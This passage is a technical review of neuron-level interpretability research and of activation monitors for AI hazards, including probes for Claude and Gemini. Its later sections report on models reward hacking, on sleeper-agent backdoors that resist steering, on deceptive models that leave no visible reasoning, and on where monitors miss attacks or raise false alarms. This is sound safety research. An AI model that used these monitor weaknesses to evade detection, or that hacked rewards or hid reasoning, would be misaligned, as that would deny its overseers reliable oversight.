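Finally, they tested the groups on 10 million new prompts. They measured each change in the model's predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model was certain of the next token and an ablation halves that token's probability, the divergence is about 0.7. A group explained a prompt if, for some set of layers, it met three conditions:

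1. Ablating the group's neurons in those layers gave a divergence of at least 0.7.
2. Ablating all MLP neurons in those layers also gave at least 0.7, which ensures that the layers matter to the prediction.
3. Ablating all MLP neurons in those layers except the group gave at most 0.2.

In the second and third tests, the researchers always left in place a few neurons that are important on more than 20% of prompts.

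The clearest example is a group of six neurons, one in each of six layers, that makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction was "essential". Without the six neurons it was "crucial". On 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in the article "an", the results were:

| MLP neurons active in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
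|---|---|
| All except the group of six | 4.99 |
| Only four "always on" neurons | 3.15 |
| The group of six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 |

The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, but on most of these prompts the model needed only a small fraction of them. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect.

The researchers then tested 100 prompts, keeping only this group and the "always on" neurons in the six layers. Removing any one of the group's six neurons barely changed the predictions. The strongest neuron could restore most of the behaviour by itself, but the other five could make up for its loss. Removing these neurons one at a time would therefore hide their importance. Other groups depend on one neuron. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

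### How much stays unexplained

The search found thousands of groups, but they explained only 10.3% of the new prompts, even though an explanation in one layer was enough to count. The share fell to 8.7% when at least four layers were required and to 3.3% when at least twelve were. The tests left the attention layers and all the other MLP layers intact, so a group could pass without accounting for how the model arrived at its prediction.

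Some groups would also pass by chance, since many groups and sets of layers could pass on each prompt. To estimate how often, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between the groups within each layer. In a smaller run based on one million prompts, the shuffled groups explained 2.9% and the real groups 9.9%. Some shuffled groups may have passed because they still contained one decisive neuron, so the 2.9% may not all be due to chance. Either way, the coverage that depends on finding the right combination of neurons is closer to 7% than to 10%.

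The same run also tested simpler ways of choosing neurons. Groups of the most active neurons, picked without using gradients, explained 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups. According to Arora and colleagues, the main work on cross-layer transcoders had compared them only with neurons chosen by activation, which now looks like a very weak baseline.

The groups mostly explain routine behavior. A language model sorted the groups from one level of detail by function, and 42% completed common phrases such as "each other", while another 20% mainly suppressed particular words. Grammar accounted for 3% of the groups but 15% of the prompts they covered. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic, copying and factual recall, accounted for 4% of the groups and 3% of the prompts. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a model may devote neurons to frequent tasks with exact answers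 because this reduces interference, but frequent tasks are also the easiest for their method to find.

For about nine prompts in ten, the search found no small group of neurons that accounted for even one layer. Some of those predictions may depend on large numbers of neurons acting together. Others may have a small mechanism that the search missed, since it covered only the last token and assigned each neuron to only one group at each level of detail. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases, so it doesn't give an upper limit on how much of the model works through small groups of neurons.

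### Splitting neurons and removing weights

Even when a neuron matters, it may still be polysemantic. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate a neuron's meanings using only its weights. Their method, ROTATE, compares a weight vector *w* with the direction for each token in the vocabulary. A vector that strongly favours a few related tokens and ignores the rest has high kurtosis, the measure of heavy tails that Elhage and colleagues had applied to the residual stream. ROTATE turns *w* into a nearby vector *v* by minimising

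*L* = −λ log(1 + kurtosis(*v*)) + 1 − cos(*w*, *v*)

The first term rewards a clear preference for a few tokens, and the rest keeps *v* close to the original. After finding one such vector, the method hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all. For a neuron that responds to both dogs and legal contracts, it might return one vector for each.

In tests on Llama and Gemma, texts written to match a vector's description activated the neuron more than other texts did for 46–71% of the vectors, depending on the layer. The figure was 33–49% for comparable directions from SAEs, but those SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to split up neurons. Removing one vector from the neuron's weights reduced the neuron's activation to nearly zero on inputs assigned to that vector and barely changed it on others. Avrahamy and colleagues had assigned each input to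 the vector it was most aligned with, which makes this result less surprising.

On passages that activated a neuron strongly but were not among its top 100, a language model chose the ROTATE descriptions over those of Choi and colleagues in 63–69% of comparisons. Weights can evidently reveal some meanings that are not apparent from the passages that activate a neuron most. But ROTATE interprets a neuron by breaking it into directions, so it's hard to count its success as evidence that neurons alone carry concepts.

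Another option is to train a model whose neurons are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept over many coordinates.

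A sparse model's circuits for 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, had about one sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the answer.

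The researchers also predicted a mistake from a circuit. One model computed how many brackets close a nested list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A longer list would be expected to dilute the average, and the full model did fail on long lists. Few explanations of neurons in ordinary models have been precise enough to predict a failure like this. Still, some units in the circuits responded to more than one thing in the wider training data.

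For a given total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps translating between the two at each layer, so that the sparse model could help explain the ordinary one. These results are preliminary.

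## October and November 2026: the dispute over whether neurons are legible after all

Gao and colleagues had to train a special kind of network to get neurons that were easy to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary networks have had such neurons all along. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, co-authored the 2020 work on InceptionV1 that made polysemantic neurons well known, so he was partly retracting his own evidence. He describes the essay as informal and a working hypothesis.

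According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, one researcher called the paper the most important in AI that year. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Cammarata has acknowledged that some people took his claims too far.

The work from these two months gives fairly good evidence that a short description can capture the role of most neurons, at least when they are strongly active. It gives weak evidence that superposition is absent, and it falls far short of showing that researchers understand a whole language model.

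### The cat, the car and a retrained InceptionV1

Cammarata now interprets the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a V shape found in both. In 2020, the researchers had considered a hidden shared property and rejected it, because the images that most activated the neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. A V shape would explain the faces and the car fronts, but less obviously the legs. The natural test, which worked for curve detectors, is to show the neuron plain V shapes at various angles, with no cat or car.

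Even if the neuron does detect a V shape, it is no better at detecting cats. But a single shape would then explain its responses to both kinds of picture, and later layers could tell the two apart by combining the neuron with fur or wheel detectors.

The car circuit mattered more because it had introduced the idea of superposition. Olah and colleagues thought the network was storing information about cars in its dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it. Suppose the car detector adds 2 to each of three dog neurons, while each breed of dog adds 3 to only one of them. A later neuron that sums them gets 6 from a car and 3 from a dog, so with a bias of −4 it would respond only to cars. A network that stores cars this way needs a later neuron with weights like these.

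Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses the combination. He attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and composition. He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another.

If no later neuron recovers the car, the storage explanation fails. But that explanation reinterprets a single circuit. A more direct test would cut the connections from the car detector to the dog neurons and measure whether the network gets worse at recognising cars. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. His criticism applies more to the reinterpreted examples than to the proposed experiment.

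In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture that made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made those layers look even worse. He kept the network's size and training data the same, but retrained it with architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. He judged 99–100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer easy to interpret.

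He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons with superposition, neurons in the smaller versions should instead have combined more unrelated things.

This is the best evidence in the vision part of the essay, because the two explanations predict different results. But the percentage depends on what the judge counts as easily interpretable. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes also needs far fewer rare features than a language model does, and rare features are what the toy networks stored in superposition.

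Cammarata himself stresses that the result also depends on the architecture. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this doesn't contradict the retraining experiment, but it does show that not every network has legible neurons.

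### How a neuron acquires offshoots

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something related, and then from there to something else. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". To someone who had not followed the neuron through training, "iy" and "do it yourself" would seem unrelated.

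He traces the idea to a little-noticed subsection of the 2021 work on CLIP, which he also worked on. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, the late layers were still messy, but the least legible neurons he could find had expanded to cover neighbouring concepts.

A person can connect almost any two concepts with enough intermediate steps, so a plausible link found afterwards is weak evidence. Training records make the idea easier to test. If it is right, "diy" should start to trigger the neuron earlier in training than "do it yourself" does.

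The two explanations also differ on which triggers should share a neuron. Superposition favours triggers that rarely occur together, whereas recursive generalization predicts related triggers, which tend to turn up in the same texts. Researchers could therefore count how often a neuron's triggers occur together and compare the result with pairs of triggers taken from different neurons.

Whether a neuron came to respond to both "iy" and "do it yourself" by growth or by chance matters less to someone using it as a detector. In either case, it raises false alarms when used to detect only one of them.

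### Ninety per cent of neuron poles

The essay's most quoted number comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each gated neuron separately and calls them poles. About 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% had two related jobs. The remaining 2–4% were not yet understood.

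In a model with as many neurons as Llama 3.1 8B, that remainder would come to between 18,000 and 37,000 poles.

Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many of the weaker activations are counted. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose its highest activation is 10. Twenty tokens activate it above 5, all in texts about the Titanic. Another 80 activate it between 1 and 5, 20 of them in texts about the Titanic and 60 in texts about other voyages. If the audit counts only activations above half the maximum, the label "Titanic" fits all 20. If it counts the 100 highest activations, "Titanic" fits only 40, while "sea voyages" fits all 100.

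His tools also made some neurons seem less coherent than they were. Some of the Titanic neuron's supposedly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", where the neuron was helping to predict the next word. The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. He examined small samples more closely, considering only strong activations, and found that about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He advises against treating any such score as precise, and says he included a rough number because early reviewers felt lost without one.

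He contrasts this picture with the OpenAI project he started in 2023, which found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different measures, so the change between them doesn't show progress. The earlier project scored how well a description predicted a neuron's activations, whereas the audit counted how many jobs a neuron seemed to have. A neuron with one job can still have activations that are hard to predict from a sentence.

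### How few activations a model needs

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments to accompany the essay. The team also works at Goodfire and includes Cammarata. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large MLP. A router selects a few experts for each token, and a shared expert processes every token.

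They first tested how many neurons matter at once. On each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in each layer's selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so someone studying what a neuron does can concentrate on those extremes.

If the loss started at 2, a 2.9% rise would add 0.058. Spread evenly, this would lower the probability of each correct token by about 6%. But the average doesn't show whether the damage was concentrated, as it was when researchers removed single units from scene classifiers. If all of the damage fell on 1% of the tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, making the correct token about 330 times less probable.

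This is why the choice of test text matters. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has seen. A theory of neurons therefore has to work on unusual inputs. The blogger asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests testing on jailbreaks, strings of random words, system prompts, "glitch tokens" that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. If such cases are rare in the test text, a model could fail on all of them without much effect on its average loss. A low average loss therefore can't settle whether neurons stay legible on these inputs, though the objection doesn't show that they become illegible.

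A second objection concerns the size of the model. The researchers who post as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. These were the results for the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts:

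| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

As Gemma 3 models got larger, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold, making the explanation of any one token longer.

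Part of this growth may come from setting the limit as a percentage of the model's loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so the same percentage allows a smaller absolute rise, 0.087 for a loss of 3 but 0.058 for a loss of 2. The counts also cover everything that contributes to the prediction. Explaining one choice, such as between "is" and "are", can take far fewer neurons, about 200 in the Llama circuits.

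The 7.8% figure from Tigges and colleagues also leaves out the shared expert, whose roughly 500 neurons per layer all stayed active. Counting them raises the share to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked the shared and selected experts' neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit. The original figure made the result look stronger than it was, but 12% is still a small share, so the basic finding holds.

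Routing could make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends an expert mostly computer code, a neuron there that responds to both code and French will look like a code neuron. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from K-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. The researchers have not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the problem may be smaller there.

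### Sorting activations by cause and effect

Since the first polysemantic neurons were found, researchers have relied on their own judgment to decide whether two triggers are related. Tigges and colleagues try to avoid this by comparing computations instead of texts. They trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later neurons use its output. These connections form a subcircuit. They then cluster similar subcircuits into "modes".

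A neuron that responds to both dogs and legal contracts has one mode if the same earlier neurons drive both responses and the same later neurons use its output in the same way, even if the pairing looks strange to a person. If the connections differ, the neuron has two modes.

Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, and the rest had a few modes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They treat the similarity of the texts that activate a neuron as a secondary question, so a neuron with one mode does not necessarily represent one concept.

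Modes are a better unit than a researcher's impression of ten passages because they reflect how the network uses the neuron. But clustering requires a standard for how similar two subcircuits must be, and a stricter standard will produce more modes, much as a larger dictionary splits features. Ranking modes by their overall causal effect also favours common ones. One neuron in the study responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes, and a rare mode like this might be the one that matters in a safety application.

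### Three tests of a description

Tigges and colleagues had AI research agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each. They then tested whether another model could use the description for three tasks:

| Task | Result | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy | Passages of random text |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations, token by token | 73% of the damage from ablation repaired | The most damage that could be repaired |
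| Write text that activates the neuron | Higher activations than any observed | A corpus of 10 billion tokens |

An accuracy of 95% against random text can overstate how well an explanation describes a neuron. Random passages seldom mention Colorado, so "places in the United States" might score nearly as well as "Colorado". A harder test would use passages about Utah. The problem is worse when the neuron rarely fires, as it was for dictionary entries. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, fewer than 2% of the passages it flags would activate the neuron.

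The simulation test is more demanding because it measures the causal effect of activations predicted from a description. These simulated activations replace those of the ablated neuron, and the score measures how much of the lost performance returns. Suppose ablation raises the loss on some text from 3.00 to 3.10, and the best possible repair under the test's conditions lowers it to 3.02. A perfect simulation would recover 0.08. One that scores 73% would recover 0.058, leaving the loss at about 3.04. A description that gets the topic right but not the strength of the activations would usually do worse.

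Bills and colleagues had scored their descriptions by correlation, which counts a correct prediction whether or not the model uses the neuron at that point. The 73% figure is therefore better evidence that a description captures a neuron's role, but it covers only strong activations and does not count damage beyond the ceiling.

Using a description to write text that activates the neuron more than anything in 10 billion tokens shows that the description identifies something that drives the neuron. This test also avoids the weakness of descriptions that merely summarise the passages they came from. But it doesn't show that the description covers everything that activates the neuron. A description of the Colorado mode could lead to very high activations even if its author had never noticed the tornadoes.

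### What neurons write

Later in November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) presented evidence from another company, using other methods. Jasmine Shone did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where Lisa Dunlap also works. They examined three reasons for abandoning neurons: that a neuron responds to unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons.

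Their answer to all three starts from what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), which applies neurons to safety tasks, calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because it always writes along the same output vector.

To read an output vector, they used the J-lens, which builds on a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, researchers nudge the residual stream at one layer and record how the final layer moves in response. They average the responses over many positions and prompts, which gives a matrix *J* for that layer. Multiplying by the matrix that turns the final layer into scores for tokens then shows which words the nudge promotes.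 For a neuron with activation *a* and output vector *w*, the effect on the score of token *t* is approximately

effect = *a* × (*u*ₜ · *Jw*)

where *u*ₜ is the direction that the model uses to score token *t*.

For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to inputs about both hacking and scripture, but it has a single role when judged by its output.

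The automated description from Choi and colleagues does not mention the name "John". The neuron's gate is open only when its activations are negative, so it adds a negative multiple of its output vector. If *u*ₜ · *Jw* for "John" were −0.5, an activation of −4 would raise the score of "John" by 2, and a positive activation would lower it. A researcher who looked only at the neuron's output vector would conclude that it suppresses the name.

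Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Promoting one concept with positive activations and a different one with negative activations does not count, because the neuron never adds both together. The J-lens expresses effects as words, so it may miss something that has no convenient word. It also averages over many prompts, so it can miss an effect that occurs only in unusual ones.

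They moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another to test whether representations change between layers. If each layer represented concepts differently, a vector that means "John" in layer 20 should mean something else, or nothing, in layer 10. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers can therefore compare neurons in different layers by their outputs, without first learning a mapping between the layers.

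The old objection was half right about facts, since making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but still readable. This fits the vowel neurons in Llama, where the other five neurons in a group of six could make up for the loss of the strongest.

A researcher can recognise related neurons more easily when they already know the fact. If the answer is "John", neurons for the Bible or for first names look relevant. A stricter test would give someone only the list of active neurons and ask which fact the model is about to state.

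### Legible neurons are compatible with superposition

Cammarata claims that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1. This is much narrower than claiming that networks do not use superposition, because superposition and polysemanticity are different, as Chan argued in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

Clean neurons make superposition in the residual stream hard to avoid. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, all writing to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so there are 112 output vectors for every dimension. If most of these neurons have distinct roles, the stream has to carry many more features than it has dimensions, and the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. Even if nine neurons in ten only duplicated others, about 11 distinct vectors would remain for each dimension.

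Inside the MLP layers, where the neurons are, the evidence against superposition is stronger but incomplete. Many neurons in the toy networks would look as if they respond to one feature at high activations and to several at low ones. Cammarata's audit and the tests by Tigges and colleagues both concentrate on strong activations, so these neurons would score well on them. The ablation result limits how much weak activations can matter on average, but not how much they can matter for rare features.

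Recursive generalization must also explain the three neurons, reported in 2023 by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, that detect "social security" only in combination. If it is the right account, the training history of those neurons should show links between "social security" and the other phrases that activate them. If it doesn't, the neurons remain evidence for superposition in a real language model, however one interprets the cars and dogs example.

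### From described neurons to an understood network

Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. He makes no such claim about a language model. According to *Media Monitor*, he says that the good news is limited and not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. He estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. That can be true even if 90% of neuron poles have one main job, because a list of what each neuron does leaves out how neurons act on each other and how attention moves information between tokens.

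The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons to predict a single token almost as well as usual. If its neurons were as legible as those of Qwen3-32B, a person could get a reasonable description of most of them, but would still have to work out how they produce the prediction together. Working out the connections between neurons is harder than describing each one, as it was when Arora and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement.

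Descriptions of individual neurons may miss some of what a network computes. Good descriptions of Llama's 28 addition neurons would capture when each one is active, but not the sum, which can only be read from the planes the neurons write to together.

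## Watching for a known hazard: probes, dictionary features and neurons compared

A monitor for a known hazard needs only one number that is high when the hazard is present and low otherwise, not an explanation of the whole network. Developers can get that number from a trained probe, a feature in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or one or more of the model's own neurons.

A second language model could instead read each conversation. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one of the researchers who built probes for Google's Gemini models recommends this for most classification tasks, except when cost matters or for hazards such as deception. A deceptive model may write nothing suspicious. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing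 out its reasoning, which makes monitors that read activations more urgent.

### How each unit becomes an alarm

A linear probe computes *w* · *h* + *b* at each token, where *h* is the activation vector and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, this takes 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for the model itself.

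A dictionary entry detects its concept with one row of the SAE's encoder, so at run time it is a linear probe trained without labels. If the SAE uses ReLU, the monitor can compute that row alone, again with 4,096 multiplications. In a top-*k* SAE, an entry is active only if it is among the *k* strongest, so the monitor has to compute every entry. With 131,072 entries, that takes about 537 million multiplications per token, or 7% of the model's own computation.

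Monitoring a neuron takes almost no extra compute because the model already computes its activation. The monitor only has to compare that activation with a cut-off. If the neuron is gated, the cut-off must be on the correct side of zero.

| | Trained probe | Dictionary entry | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples to find it | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Other preparation | None | Train a dictionary and describe its entries | Describe the neurons |
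| Multiplications per token | 4,096 | 4,096 (ReLU) or 537 million (top-*k*) | None |
| After fine-tuning | Refit on the old examples | Check that the dictionary still fits, or retrain it | Check that the description still fits |
| For a newly trained model | Refit on the old examples | Start again | Start again |

Probes, dictionary features and neurons all need labelled examples to set the cut-off and measure the error rates. Choosing a neuron or dictionary feature by its description avoids the need for labels only when selecting it. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) considers avoiding labels by asking the monitored model whether the hazard is present. This requires additional passes through the model for every conversation.

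A probe is the easiest of the three to recreate for a new model, because its labelled examples are text that the developer can run through any model. A retrained SAE may not contain the same entry. Paulo and Belrose found this even when they changed only the random initialization. Neurons keep their positions when developers fine-tune a model, but a model trained from scratch has different neurons.

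### One hazard in 100,000

Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is hazardous, and a monitor catches 90% of the hazardous exchanges and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. In a million exchanges, it would catch 9 of the 10 hazardous ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

Catching the tenth hazardous exchange would hardly change that proportion. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall more than a hundredfold, to about 9 in a million. Such a low rate is also hard to measure. A monitor that raises no false alarms on 10,000 harmless test prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence), or 300 per million.

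The usual remedy is to have a language model check whatever the probe flags. The cost of checking harmless traffic is then

total cost = cost of the probe + *f* × cost of the second classifier

where *f* is the share of harmless exchanges that the probe passes on. If the probe adds 0.1% to the model's computation and the second classifier costs as much as the model itself, an *f* of 0.1% brings the total to 0.2%. The developer could lower the probe's cut-off to catch more hazards. If it then passed on 5% of harmless exchanges, the total would be 5.1%.

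The second stage helps more if the two classifiers make different mistakes. If the second classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless exchanges it received, 10 of the 1,000 false alarms would remain. But a language model may wrongly flag the same harmless exchanges that a probe does. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks. If all 1,000 false alarms were like those questions, about 140 would remain, compared with eight or nine real hazards.

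### Probes built for Claude and Gemini

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well linear probes detect prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They trained the probes on activations from a model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. They compared the probes with smaller language models they trained on the same task.

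A probe that averaged the activations over all tokens did worse than even the smallest of these models, because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long prompt. Their better version scores each token separately and keeps a running average in which every new score counts for half:

average at token *t* = ½ × score at token *t* + ½ × average at token *t* − 1

The prompt's final score is the highest value this average reaches. For token scores of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, the running average is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375, so the final score is 0.75, and adding harmless tokens to the end of the prompt would not lower it.

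This probe's performance fell between that of two separate classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. The probe used about 0.1%, though that figure is illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's design secret. As the first of two stages, it cut the compute used by the largest classifier more than tenfold without significantly reducing the whole system's accuracy. The score used in these comparisons covers false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, so it doesn't show how the probes would perform at the much lower rates that a very rare hazard requires.

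Anthropic later combined linear probes with separate classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a system that refuses 0.05% of production traffic. It therefore wrongly refuses at most 500 exchanges per million. Anthropic reports that the system adds about 1% more computation, compared with 23.7% for its earlier classifiers.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They deliberately tested the probes on kinds of input that differed from the training data. Most of the long prompts, for example, contained over 900,000 tokens, nearly all of it ordinary code, while the probes had learned only from short ones. The results for three of the probes, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, were:

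| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 1.05% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 1.01% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 0.3% |

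The running average solves the problem of dilution, but taking its highest value over a long prompt gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm. If each stretch of ten tokens had a one-in-a-million chance of raising one, a prompt of 900,000 tokens, with 90,000 such stretches, would raise at least one about 9% of the time. The running-average probe flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

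The attention probe is the one that the researchers selected for further experiments. It passes each token's activations through a small neural network and then computes two kinds of number from the result, a value *v*ⱼ that indicates how harmful token *j* looks and a weight *α*ⱼ that indicates how much the token should count. For every window of ten tokens, it computes

window score = Σ *α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σ *α*ⱼ

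and it keeps the highest result. The weights allow the probe to ignore uninformative tokens within a window. They also made it more reliable on long prompts without any long training examples, which would have made training 22 times as expensive.

Across all the tests, the attention probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Flash, the combined error was lower than either alone, though the uncertainty was wide. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, which is sensible when attacks are rare. But with this weighting, the probe that missed 99% of long attacks had an error of only 6.18%, so a developer who looked only at that number would not notice the failure.

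The best of these probes use a small neural network that can combine activations in nonlinear ways, with several sets of weights per probe, rather than reading a single direction. *Aggregate and conquer* (2025) combines directions from several layers into one detector. For a developer who only wants to detect a hazard accurately, neither a single neuron nor a single direction is necessarily the right unit.

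All of these error rates could be much worse against people who deliberately try to evade the monitor.

### Cheating and hidden triggers

Harmful requests are relatively easy to label because the evidence is in the text. Deception is harder to label because someone has to know that the model was deceiving. Researchers therefore often create examples of deception, and a probe trained on them may learn what is peculiar to those examples.

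Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studied a related hazard, in which a model gets a good score by a shortcut, such as copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem itself. The researchers wrote two groups of simple synthetic examples in code and found a direction by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. They report that probes for this signal work well outside their training data and catch cases that language models miss when reading the monitored model's written reasoning.

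The web texts that most activated the direction give some evidence of what it stood for. One described computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another described a program that cheated at turning aerial photographs into maps. Both fit the label, but they are texts about cheating rather than cases of it, and Templeton and colleagues had warned about the same gap for deception. The detection of actual reward hacking is better evidence of what the direction stood for.

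False alarms are also much less of a problem for reward hacking, which occurred in between 50% and 96% of attempts when three open models were tested on three benchmarks. If half of a million attempts are hacks, the monitor from the base-rate example would catch 450,000 and raise only 500 false alarms. Good results on a common behaviour therefore don't show that a probe could find a rare one.

A direction that detects a hazard may also be useless for preventing it. Anthropic reported that simple probes can catch "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor that makes them misbehave when a trigger appears in the input. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a direction from the six questions Anthropic had used and tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering along it. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the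 trigger itself worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor wouldn't normally know the trigger.

### Dictionary entries against ordinary probes

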